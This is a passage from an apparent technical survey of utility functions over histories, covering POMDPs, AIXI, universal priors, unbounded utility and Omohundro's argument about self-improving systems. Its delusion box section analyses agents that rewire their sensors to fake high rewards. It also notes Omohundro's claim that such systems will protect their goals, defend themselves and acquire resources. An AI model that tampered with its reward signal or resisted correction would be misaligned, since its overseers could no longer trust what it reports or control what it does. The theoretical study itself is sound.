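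This agent satisfies all the axioms, since it maximises the expected value of a utility function on histories. The process is also Markov. But a policy that depends only on the current state must choose "A" in C with the same probability $q$ whatever came before, so it is right with probability $0.5q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5$. Randomising doesn't help, and neither does knowing the step number. A policy with memory is always right and gets an expected utility of 1.

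No choice of rewards on these states and actions can represent the agent's preferences. A sum of rewards would have the form $f(\text{first state}) + g(\text{answer})$, so the two matching histories would have the same combined total as the two mismatching ones, $f(A) + f(B) + g(\text{“A”}) + g(\text{“B”})$. The agent's utilities add up to 2 for the matching histories and 0 for the mismatching ones, and changing the scale or the zero point cannot make those sums equal.

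In another abstract from 1964, which Celebratio Mathematica reproduces, Blackwell considers an agent that observes a pair $(x,y)$, chooses an action $a$ and receives an income $u(y,a)$. He shows that if the pair comes from a known distribution, the agent gains nothing by letting its choice depend on $x$. The theorem assumes that $x$ doesn't affect the income once $y$ and $a$ are fixed. This assumption fails in the naming problem, where $x$ is the first state and $y$ is always C, because the agent's utility depends on $x$.

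More generally, an agent can forget how it reached a state if every history that ends there leads to the same ranking of the lotteries over what comes next. By the uniqueness part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the past can then change the utilities of the continuations only by multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each. Discounted rewards satisfy this condition because $\gamma^t$ is the multiplier and the discounted sum of the rewards so far is the constant. In the naming problem, by contrast, starting in A rather than B reverses the ranking of the two answers. Mathematicians have since studied which further axioms make a utility function a sum of rewards.

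An agent with a utility function on histories can still use dynamic programming if it treats each history as a state. Its expected utility is an average over the histories it might reach by step $t$, and what it does after one of those histories has no effect on its prospects after the others. The best overall policy must therefore be the best from each history that has a positive probability. For a process of $T$ steps, this gives

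$$V(h_t) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s_t,a)\, V(h_t, a, s'), \qquad V(h_T) = u(h_T).$$

The MIT slides call this kind of repair "state augmentation". In the naming problem, it splits C into "C after A" and "C after B". Each new state then has a reward for the right answer, and a policy that depends only on the new state gets 1. The result also matches Bellman's original setup, in which the return depends only on the final state. If the final state includes the whole history, his equation covers every utility function on finite histories.

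Treating each history as a state can greatly increase the number of states. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there can be as many as $|S|^{t+1}|A|^t$ histories up to step $t$. A 1950s computer could handle Howard's 50 states, but with only two mailing options per season, there could have been $50^9 \times 2^8$, or about $5 \times 10^{17}$, histories over eight seasons.

The agent often needs to remember much less than the full history. In the naming problem it needs one bit. An agent that wants to work exactly once needs to remember only whether it has worked zero times, once, or more than once, which at most triples the number of states. An agent that cares about the square root of its total reward needs a running total. If the state describes the whole world, even this may be unnecessary, because A and B would usually leave different traces, so the two versions of C would already be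 different states. The agent then has to add to the state only the past events that matter to it and have left no trace.

Treating histories as states also makes results about stationary policies less useful. No history ever recurs, so every deterministic policy is stationary, and an endless process has infinitely many histories even if it has finitely many original states. An optimal policy may not exist. Suppose the agent's utility is $1 - 1/n$ if it first upgrades the machine at step $n$, and 0 if it never does. Waiting one more step is always better than upgrading now, but waiting forever gives 0, so no policy is optimal.

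### States the agent cannot see

An agent can use an augmented state only if it knows what the state is. If an upgrade leaves no visible sign of success, for example, the agent has to act without knowing whether the machine is improved or broken. Åström gave a general treatment of such problems in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). Operations researchers later named the model a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

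A POMDP adds to the MDP a set of percepts and the probabilities $O(o \mid s',a)$ that the agent receives percept $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The agent's policy can depend only on its interaction history, from which it can work out a belief state $b$, which gives the probability $b(s)$ that the current state is $s$. After action $a$ and percept $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s',a) \sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}.$$

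The sum in the numerator is the probability of the next state $s'$ given the old belief and the action. Multiplying by $O(o \mid s',a)$ gives more weight to the states in which the percept was likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that after an upgrade a test lamp lights with probability 0.9 if the machine is improved and 0.3 if it is broken. The agent initially assigns probability 0.8 to the machine being improved. This probability rises to $0.72/(0.72+0.06) \approx 0.92$ if the lamp lights and falls to $0.08/(0.08+0.14) \approx 0.36$ if it stays dark. The agent can then choose, once and for all, to keep the machine, which earns 2 per step if improved and nothing if broken, or to exchange it for one that earns 1 per step for certain. Keeping the machine is better if the probability that it is improved is above one half, so the agent should keep it if the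 lamp lights and exchange it otherwise. This gives an expected reward of $0.78 \times 2 \times 0.923 + 0.22 \times 1 \approx 1.66$ per step. Without the lamp, the agent would keep the machine and expect 1.6. It would therefore give up as much as 0.06 per step to have the test, even though the test does not change the machine.

For discounted rewards, the belief state contains everything the agent needs from the interaction history. It determines the expected reward of each action, $\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)$, and the probabilities of the next percept and hence of the next belief. The beliefs are therefore the states of a new, fully observable MDP, and the Bellman equation holds for it. The agent can treat uncertainty about the transition probabilities in the same way. If it doesn't know whether upgrades succeed with probability 0.8 or 0.4, the true probability becomes a hidden part of the state,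 and the agent's initial subjective probabilities, in Savage's sense, are the starting belief.

The new MDP is much harder to solve. Even two hidden states give a continuous range of beliefs, one for each probability between 0 and 1. Over a finite horizon, the optimal value is still a simple function of the belief, convex and made of flat pieces. In the lamp example, the best expected reward per step is the larger of 1 and $2b$, where $b$ is the belief that the machine is improved. Over an infinite horizon, later work has shown that no algorithm can solve every problem of this kind exactly, whereas finite MDPs have efficient algorithms.

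A belief about the current state is also enough only when the agent's utility is a sum of rewards on states and actions. In the naming problem, an agent that has reached C knows its current state for certain, but this doesn't help it choose an answer. If it observed the first state imperfectly, it must keep a belief about whether that state was A or B. For a general utility function on histories, the agent needs a belief about the whole history so far.

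## Utility over interaction histories and universe histories: AIXI and after, 2000–2025

In a partially observable process, an agent can work out its beliefs only if it already knows which hidden states are possible and how probable each transition is. In 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* proposed an agent that starts without this knowledge. The agent, later called AIXI, considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives simpler programs more weight. It maximises rewards that arrive with its percepts. Anyone who replaces the rewards with another utility function has to choose whether the function should rank interaction histories, which are the agent's own records of actions and percepts, or the universe histories behind those records.

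### A model without states

At each step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot that moves its motors and sends data packets. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The interaction history before step $t$ is

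$$h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}.$$

A policy $\pi$ works as before, and an environment $\nu$ gives the probability of each percept after each history and action. Together they determine the probability of any interaction history:

$$\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\, \nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}, a_k).$$

This has the same form as the formula for an MDP, except that the environment's factors may also depend on the entire past. A policy still determines a lottery, now over interaction histories.

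An MDP is the special case in which only the last observation and the current action matter:

$$\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t) = \nu(e_t \mid o_{t-1}, a_t).$$

The last observation then serves as the state. Leike points out that learning agents lack this property because their behavior depends on more than the last exchange. An environment that contains a learning agent, such as a mechanic who gets better at upgrades with practice, therefore need not be an MDP.

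Conversely, treating each interaction history as a state turns any environment into a POMDP with infinitely many states, so the older models can represent every process that the general model can.

### Building AIXI

If the agent knew the true environment $\mu$, it could find its best action by Bellman's method of working backwards from the end of its life. Hutter says this part is not new. His contribution is to handle the usual case, in which $\mu$ is unknown, by replacing $\mu$ with a weighted average over a very large class of environments.

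The class contains every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate ever more closely from below. Some of these programs may run forever without producing the next percept, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Leike argues on physical grounds that computable environments are enough. A finite volume with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information and change its state only finitely often per second, and there is no evidence that our universe does anything a program could not.

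The weight of an environment depends on the length of its description. Fix a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$ on this machine, and the weight is

$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

Each extra bit in a program halves its weight. The machine accepts no program that is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1. Ray Solomonoff used weights of this kind in 1964 to predict sequences.

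The weighted average, or universal mixture, is

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}),$$

where $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ is the probability of the percepts $e_1, \dots, e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1, \dots, a_t$. As the agent gathers percepts, Bayes's rule shifts weight towards the environments that made those percepts likely. An alternative definition uses deterministic programs directly. It adds up $2^{-\ell(q)}$ over every program $q$ that returns the percepts when it receives the actions, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length. The two definitions need not give the same numbers, but either yields a universal mixture.

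For an agent that lives for $m$ steps, AIXI's action at step $t$ is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_t + \dots + r_m)\, \xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}).$$

The formula alternates between maxima over actions and sums over percepts. Evaluating it from the inside out is dynamic programming with histories as states. The maximum over $a_{t+1}$ comes after the sum over $e_t$ because the agent will have seen $e_t$ before it chooses $a_{t+1}$. In the same way, the agent with the test lamp could wait for the light before deciding whether to exchange its machine.

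For example, suppose that only two programs fit the agent's history so far, and both describe the upgradable machine. Upgrades always succeed in one program, which is 50 bits long, and always fail in the other, which is 52 bits long. The weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the mixture gives an upgrade a 0.8 chance of success. As in the original example, upgrading first is the better choice over three steps, by 3.2 to 3. But here the 0.8 comes entirely from the agent's uncertainty about which program it faces, and a single upgrade removes that uncertainty.

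### Why no computer can run AIXI

AIXI is a definition, not an algorithm. Its mixture depends on what every program outputs, and, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains, no general method can determine whether a given program will halt. The paper adds that AIXI can still be "limit-computed", meaning that a computation can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, though it never signals that it has done so.

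Leike shows that AIXI itself is not limit computable, but that for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there are limit computable policies whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's. The tolerance helps when two actions have exactly equal values. The running estimates of those values may swap order forever, in which case a program that always picks the action with the higher estimate never settles on one.

Hutter also describes a version of AIXI that limits computation time and program length. It considers only programs of up to $l$ bits, runs each for up to $t$ steps before every action, and uses formal proofs about the programs to choose which one's output to use. Computing each action takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. For programs of up to 100 bits, that is about $10^{30}$ times as long as running a single program for $t$ steps.

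### How much depends on the prior

Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. But the weights depend on the universal machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. This matters little for passive prediction, since switching machines changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee, because it learns the consequences of the actions it takes but generally not what would have happened if it had acted differently.

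Their main construction uses the fact that a universal prior only has to give every environment in the class some positive weight. One can therefore add a large weight to any chosen environment and still have a universal prior. Let $\pi$ be any computable policy, such as "never upgrade". Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The new mixture is

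$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi.$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts make the same predictions, so their weights stay in the ratio $1 : \varepsilon$ whatever it perceives. If rewards are scaled so that every value lies between 0 and 1, an agent that deviates gets 0 from the first part and at most 1 from the second. Deviating is therefore worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. Following $\pi$ is worth the same under $\xi'$ as under $\xi$, so AIXI will follow $\pi$ as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from it. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it never tries an upgrade unless the value it expects from working falls to 1 percent of the maximum or below. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

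A second construction makes AIXI indifferent between all policies. For an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps and two possible actions, Leike and Hutter define a universal machine that reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a key and uses it to scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all keys, the percepts don't depend on the actions, so every policy is optimal. They concede that this machine is unnatural. Its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime, and the result fails if the lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

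The dogmatic prior is a more serious problem because it undermines Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which is an agent's expected reward across all environments, weighted by a universal prior. With a suitable prior, "do nothing" scores almost the maximum, and an AIXI that uses the wrong prior scores almost the minimum. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter show that for each policy, this class contains environments that reward it and punish the rest. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, so Hutter's theorem is true but does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

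These priors are adversarial, and nobody has shown that an ordinary programming language would lead to one. But there is also no criterion for what makes a universal machine natural. Savage's axioms allow an agent to have badly wrong beliefs, even when AIXI's preference for short programs is added.

### Utility over the record, and the delusion box

In AIXI's formula, the rewards appear only in the sum $r_t + \dots + r_m$. We can replace this sum with a utility function on the complete interaction history, $U(a_1 e_1 \dots a_m e_m)$, and leave the rest unchanged. Percepts then need not contain rewards. Utility can depend on whether the agent works exactly once, or on the worst moment in its record, and the agent needs no extra memory because the formula already uses the whole history.

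Such a function must give the same utility to any two universe histories that leave the same record. Suppose the agent learns the machine's output from a meter and its utility is the sum of the readings. Besides working and upgrading, it can spend a step rewiring the meter, which then shows 2 at every later step, whatever the machine produces. Over three steps, rewiring first gives readings of 0, 2 and 2, for a guaranteed total of 4, while upgrading first gives an expected total of 3.2. The agent therefore rewires the meter, although the machine produces only 2 units in the remaining two steps.

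Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied this problem in general in 2011. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes their "delusion box" as a function $d: O \to O$ that the agent may use to change the observations it receives from the environment. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that maximises rewards will use the box, because it can give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step inside the box and expects an average below 1 outside. They make a related argument for an agent whose goal is a condition on its observations. An agent that seeks to predict its observations will also use the box, because the box's output is easier to predict than the world. Hibbard notes that these arguments, though stated formally, are not complete proofs.

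Their exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which values percepts it could not have predicted. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), explains why this agent may leave the box alone. The agent supplies the box's code, so if that code cannot generate random observations, the agent can learn little from the box's output but can still learn from an unpredictable environment. Such an agent doesn't help a designer who wants a machine to produce something in particular.

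The agent's actions are also part of its record, so the utility function could penalise the action "rewire the meter". But the penalty would have to cover every sequence of actions that leads to a false reading, and the agent would look for one that the designer had missed. Finding one would not be a mistake by the agent's own utility function. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, compares an agent with a utility function on percepts to a person who cares about perceiving family and friends but not about the family and friends themselves.

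### Utility over what happens

A different utility function could rank what happens in the world. AIXI's hypotheses make this possible, because a deterministic program $q$, together with the agent's actions, fixes everything that happens in that program, whether or not the agent perceives it. Write the mixture as a sum over programs, move the utility inside that sum, and let it depend on the program and the actions:

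$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \;\sum_{q:\, q(a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} U(q, a_{1:m})\, 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Percepts now serve only as evidence about which program is running. In the meter example, $U$ can count the units the machine produces in $q$ and ignore the readings. Rewiring then has a utility of 2, always working has 3, and upgrading first has 3.2, so the agent upgrades. Hibbard's own proposal similarly defines utility on a model that the agent learns from its interactions.

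This solution makes the utility function much harder to write. A program is a string of bits with no labels for its parts, and $U$ must detect a machine in any program that might contain one. It must also assign a value to programs that contain none. Some of these may compute only what the meter would show, and so return the same percepts as a program with a machine, whatever the agent does. The agent's estimate of how much the machine really produces would then depend on which program is shorter.

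*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, works through a simple case of recognising something in an arbitrary universe. It starts with an agent inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change by a fixed rule based on their neighbours' states. A glider is a small pattern that moves across the grid. The agent's utility is the sum over time of the number of gliders in the part of the grid it can influence, with later times discounted. That part grows only with the square of time, so the discounted sum stays bounded.

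So far the agent assumes that it lives in the Game of Life. To drop that assumption, the essay represents every possible universe as an endless sequence of zeros and ones and weights them as Solomonoff did. It then fixes a code that translates each sequence into a history of the grid, including histories that break the rule. The new utility function favours histories in which many cells obey the rule and many of those cells contain gliders. An agent with this function would search the physical universe for anything that works like the Game of Life and try to fill it with gliders.

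The choice of code changes the weights by a factor of at most about $2^K$, where $K$ is the complexity of translating between two codes. The essay treats this effect as marginal, but even a 20-bit translation allows a factor of about a million.

In the discussion below the essay, one reader objected that a Game of Life in our universe would probably run as software on a computer. The code would then have to find such a game in the motions of particles, which is most of the problem, or else the agent could care only about universes whose basic physics is the Game of Life. Another reader questioned whether Solomonoff's weights should determine how much an agent cares about each part of reality, since under them a moment with a short description counts for more than one without. The essay's author replied that without such a penalty for remote places, random fluctuations would dominate the total.

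Endless histories need a further condition. Suppose an agent has a utility of 1 if it ever presses a button and 0 if it never does. At each step it loses nothing by waiting, but if it always waits, it gets 0. The essay excludes this utility function by requiring upper semicontinuity, which means that if a sequence of histories approaches a limit and their utilities approach some value, the limit must have at least that utility. Histories in which the agent presses the button later and later all have a utility of 1, and they approach the history in which it never presses the button. That history would therefore need a utility of at least 1, but this function gives it 0.

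### Unbounded utility

The glider function is bounded by design. For utility functions on percepts, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) models the environment as a function on the natural numbers and proves that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. De Blanc (2009) extends this result to an agent that keeps interacting with its environment.

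The theorem assumes that the agent gives every computable deterministic environment a positive probability, and that there is a computable positive lower bound on each of these probabilities. Weights such as $2^{-i}$ for the $i$-th program in a list meet both conditions. The utility function is defined on infinite sequences of percepts, and de Blanc requires it to be "computably unbounded from above". This means that, for any given number, an algorithm can find a finite beginning that guarantees a utility above that number, even among sequences that agree with the agent's past.

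For example, suppose that at each step the agent perceives either "item made" or "receipt". Its utility is the number of items before the first receipt, or 0 if no receipt ever comes. A million items followed by a receipt guarantee a utility of a million, whatever happens later.

The proof constructs environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink. It turns any program that prints a number $n$ into an environment that ignores the agent's actions, first repeating the percepts the agent has already received and then producing $n$ items and a receipt. The environment's description need not be much longer than the program. A 100-bit environment has a weight of about $10^{-30}$, but if its utility is $10^{100}$, it adds about $10^{70}$ to the expectation.

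To show that this happens infinitely often, let $B(j)$ be the largest number that any of the first $j$ programs prints before halting. $B$ exceeds every computable function infinitely often. The lower bound on the agent's probabilities is computable, so one divided by the probability of these environments stays below some computable function of $j$. For infinitely many $j$, some environment therefore has a utility of at least one divided by its probability, and its term in the expected utility is at least 1. Past percepts don't prevent this, because these environments fit them perfectly and so lose no probability.

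A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 has no finite value. By the theorem, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined, and it is always undefined if the utility function is also computably unbounded from below. In the example with the receipt, utilities are never negative, so every policy has infinite expected utility and the agent has no basis for choosing between them. Ranking lotteries this way would also violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, since any mixture that gives an infinitely good lottery even a tiny probability is itself infinitely good.

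De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this result, including allowing fewer environments or choosing an uncomputable utility function. One could also define utility on something other than percepts, which the theorem does not cover, though he thinks the argument may extend to some of these functions. The simplest remedy is a bounded utility function, for which the expectation always converges. AIXI's total discounted reward is bounded because each reward lies within fixed limits and the discount factors have a finite sum.

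### Histories that may break off

AIXI's hypotheses include programs that stop producing percepts at some point, and no algorithm can filter them all out. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine how a general utility function should deal with them. Suppose a hypothesis gives some history a probability of 0.5 but gives all possible continuations of that history a total of only 0.4. The remaining 0.1, which Wyeth and Hutter call the semimeasure loss, is not assigned to any longer history.

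The missing 0.1 can be read as the chance that the interaction ends there, as if the agent died. The utility function must then rank finite histories too. Wyeth and Hutter prove that each such hypothesis then corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over both finite and endless histories, so expected utility has its usual meaning.

The other interpretation is that the missing probability represents ignorance. The hypothesis doesn't specify what comes next, so the agent may divide the 0.1 among the continuations in any way, which gives it a set of probability distributions instead of one. Wyeth and Hutter judge each policy by its lowest expected utility over this set. They calculate it with the Choquet integral, a form of expectation for probabilities that need not be additive.

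For discounted sums of rewards that are never negative and can be 0, they prove that both readings give the same value, because the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros, which has the same value as death. With other rewards the readings can disagree. In one of their examples, an agent can take action 1 for a reward of 1, or action 2 for a reward of 2 with a 0.5 chance that the interaction stops before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1. If stopping means death, always taking action 2 has a value of only $2/3$. If stopping means ignorance, the worst the agent can imagine is a reward of 1 at every step from then on, because the example has no lower reward. This adds another $2/3$, so action 2 has a value of $4/3$ and is the better choice.

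Wyeth and Hutter then define AIXI for any continuous, non-negative utility function on histories and show that an optimal policy exists. Continuity means that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. This condition rules out the agent from the previous section that could always gain by upgrading one step later. With finitely many actions and percepts, a continuous utility function is also bounded, so de Blanc's theorem does not apply to it. But these functions still rank interaction histories, and an agent maximising one may prefer a delusion box.

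Wyeth and Hutter also find that the ignorance reading has a computational advantage. If an algorithm can approximate the utility of each infinite history from below, another algorithm can do the same for the value of the best policy. On the death reading this can fail when some rewards are negative, because death is then better than the worst continuation. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches an agent's real chance of dying, but they concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

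## Omohundro's argument that self-improving systems become expected utility maximisers, 2007–2012

AIXI maximises expected reward because Hutter defined it that way. A machine that engineers build from neural networks or evolved programs is not defined this way, and has no obvious reason to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. In 2007 Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company Self-Aware Systems worked on programs that rewrite themselves, argued that breaking the axioms wastes resources, and that a system that can change itself will do so to stop the waste. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) concludes that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture from von Neumann's work in economics, an expected utility maximiser that keeps its preferences separate from its beliefs.

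### From scarce resources to expected utility

In Omohundro's sense, a self-improving system has models of its own program, its hardware and the logic it reasons with, and it can change any part of itself. No such system existed when he described the idea in his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007). The argument itself is easiest to follow in Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), and it has four premises:

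1. Pursuing any goal takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), and for almost any goal it helps to have more of them.
2. A vulnerability is a pattern of choice that burns up a system's resources with no benefit from the system's own point of view. Removing one leaves more for the system's goals.
3. A self-improving system will look for its vulnerabilities and remove them, including those that nobody exploits yet.
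4. A system with no vulnerabilities acts as an expected utility maximiser.

It follows that self-improving systems become expected utility maximisers, whatever their original design.

Omohundro talks about vulnerabilities because axioms apply only to those who accept them, and it is hard to show that a machine with a complicated history must obey a particular list of axioms. He thinks it is much stronger to argue that disobeying them would put the machine at a disadvantage.

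The third premise is meant to separate machines from animals. Omohundro tells of a male bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival, flew at it for hours, and came back every day for a month. If the species had evolved among such cars, natural selection would have removed the habit, because birds that ignored bumpers would have had more offspring. But evolution only corrects mistakes in situations that arise, whereas a self-improving system can consider situations it has never met and correct itself in advance.

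Omohundro says that a system has to weigh the drawbacks of each of these corrections against the chance that it helps. He argues that the drawbacks are small when correcting circular preferences, because a utility function takes few resources to store and ranks outcomes by number, so the preferences it represents cannot be circular. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he adds that the resulting systems will tend to protect their utility functions, defend themselves and acquire resources.

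### Circular preferences

Suppose an agent prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and will spend 2 litres of fuel on each drive to a city it prefers. If it leaves Palo Alto with 30 litres, it is back after three drives with 24, and after five rounds the tank is empty. Planning ahead doesn't help the agent decide where to stop, because whichever city it is in, it prefers another.

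This agent can lose even if nobody takes advantage of it. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* retells the story with taxi rides and measures the loss in time. No one else gains that time, and the agent could have spent it on other things it wants.

Whether driving in circles is wasteful depends on how outcomes are defined. In this example, the outcomes are places. In his talks, Omohundro instead defines the utility function over possible futures, and an agent with preferences over whole futures wastes nothing by driving in circles if it likes doing so.

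### Known odds

The second kind of vulnerability arises when the agent bets at known odds, as on a roulette wheel. The agent described earlier has a machine with a 0.75 chance of arriving broken. It violates independence because it plans to upgrade the machine, but prefers to work without upgrading if the machine arrives in working order.

Before the delivery, the agent holds a contract to work the machine without upgrading it, which gives a 0.25 chance of 3 units. It would rather have a contract to upgrade the machine, which gives a 0.2 chance of 4, so it pays a trader 0.01 units to switch. If the machine arrives broken, the agent has paid 0.01 for nothing. If the machine arrives in working order, the agent prefers a certain 3 to a 0.8 chance of 4, so it pays another 0.01 to switch back. It then has its original contract and is 0.02 poorer, so it loses in both cases.

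The trader's scheme works only on an agent that considers each offer in isolation. An agent that foresees the second switch has no reason to pay for the first, and one that sticks to its plan won't pay for the second. Philosophers have since looked for money pumps (series of trades that take an agent's money in this way) that also work on agents who know every offer in advance, notably Johan Gustafsson in a 2022 book on the subject.

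In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Thornley (2023) criticises Omohundro's treatment of known odds. Thornley quotes Omohundro's claim to have a version of the expected utility theorem "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms", and finds the argument too quick to make much sense of. Omohundro presents it as a simpler variant of an argument Green published in 1987. But Green assumed all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except independence, and claimed that his argument gave only qualified support even to independence. A simpler variant would still need those other axioms.

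### Dutch bets

When the odds are a matter of opinion, as in a horse race, the vulnerability is what Omohundro calls a Dutch bet, a set of bets that the agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee it a loss.

Suppose an agent gives three horses probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and will buy or sell any ticket at its expected payoff. A bookmaker sells it a ticket on each horse, and each ticket pays 100 if that horse wins. The agent pays 50, 40 and 20, or 110 in all. Exactly one horse wins, so the agent gets 100 back and loses 10. If its probabilities had added up to 0.9, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from the agent for 90 and collected 100. The bookmaker can make a sure profit unless the probabilities add up to exactly 1.

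Bets at different times put a similar constraint on how the agent revises its probabilities. In the test lamp example, an agent that assigns a probability of 0.8 to the machine being improved should expect the lamp to light with probability 0.78, and should raise the 0.8 to about 0.92 if it lights. Suppose instead that the agent will ignore the lamp and stay at 0.8, and that the bookmaker knows this.

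Before the test, the bookmaker sells the agent a ticket for 92 that pays 100 if the machine is improved, with a full refund if the lamp stays dark. He also sells it a second ticket for 7.80 that pays 10 if the lamp lights. The agent considers both prices fair. If the lamp lights, the agent sells the first ticket back for 80, losing 12, and gains 2.20 on the second, for a net loss of 9.80. If the lamp stays dark, it gets the refund on the first ticket but loses the 7.80 it paid for the second. An agent that follows Bayes's rule would have valued the first ticket at 92 after the lamp lit and refused to sell it for 80.

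Thornley points out that these arguments constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. They also assume that the agent prices each ticket at its expected monetary payoff and will buy all of them. Betting at such prices is already a form of expected utility maximisation, so Dutch bets cannot show on their own that an agent must maximise expected utility.

### The formula for rational action

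In 2012 Omohundro wrote down exactly what a fully rational agent would do. The slides of Omohundro's *Positive Artificial Intelligence* repeat the equation under the title "The Formula for Intelligence!". Time runs from step 1 to step $N$. At each step the agent receives a percept $e_t$, which he calls a sensation, and then takes an action $a_t$. The utility function $U(e_1,\dots,e_N)$ ranks complete sequences of percepts. The prior $P(e_1,\dots,e_N \mid a_1,\dots,a_N)$ gives the agent's initial probability for each of these sequences, given what it does. The rational action at step $t$ is

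$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_{t+1},\dots,e_N} U(e_1,\dots,e_N)\, P(e_1,\dots,e_N \mid a_1,\dots,a_t, a_{t+1}^*,\dots,a_N^*).$$

The starred actions on the right are the agent's own later choices, and each depends on percepts that have not arrived yet. The agent therefore has to work backwards from the end. Write $h_t = e_1 a_1 \dots a_{t-1} e_t$ for its interaction history when it chooses $a_t$, and $V(h_t)$ for the best expected utility from there. Then

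$$V(h_t) = \max_a \sum_e P(e \mid h_t, a)\, V(h_t, a, e), \qquad V(h_N) = U(e_1,\dots,e_N).$$

Percepts cannot depend on later actions, so the conditional probability is

$$P(e \mid h_t, a) = \frac{P(e_1,\dots,e_t,e \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a)}{P(e_1,\dots,e_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})}.$$

The agent learns through this division, which discards every percept sequence inconsistent with what the agent has seen. Omohundro's formula leaves out the denominator, but this does not affect the choice because the denominator is the same for every action now available.

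This is dynamic programming with histories as states, the method that AIXI also uses. Omohundro mentions Hutter's universal prior as one option for $P$. His $U$ depends only on the percepts, so an action affects utility only through the percepts that follow it. The last action $a_N$ does not affect utility, because no percept follows it.

The formula reduces to a Markov decision process when each percept reveals the complete state, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and $U$ is a sum of discounted rewards on states. The agent can then ignore its past rewards and use Bellman's equation.

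Omohundro estimates that without these conditions the computation takes on the order of $N \cdot S^N \cdot A^N$ computational steps, where $S$ and $A$ are now the numbers of possible percepts and actions. There are $S^N$ percept sequences and $A^N$ action sequences, so the agent has $S^N A^N$ complete records to consider, each $N$ time steps long. With 10 percepts, 3 actions and 20 time steps, the total is about $7 \times 10^{30}$ computational steps. Bellman's method needed only 600 evaluations for an MDP with 10 states and the same numbers of actions and time steps.

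### Rationally shaped systems

Since no real system can carry out this calculation, Omohundro also asked what a system looks like if it is as rational as its limits allow. He calls it a rationally shaped system. It is a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states $m$. Each percept changes the internal state by a fixed rule $T$, and the new internal state determines the action by another fixed rule $A$:

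$$m_t = T(e_t, m_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = A(m_t).$$

A fully rational designer, whom Omohundro calls the shaper, chooses both rules from a class $C$ of automata that respect the limits on memory and computation. The best choice is

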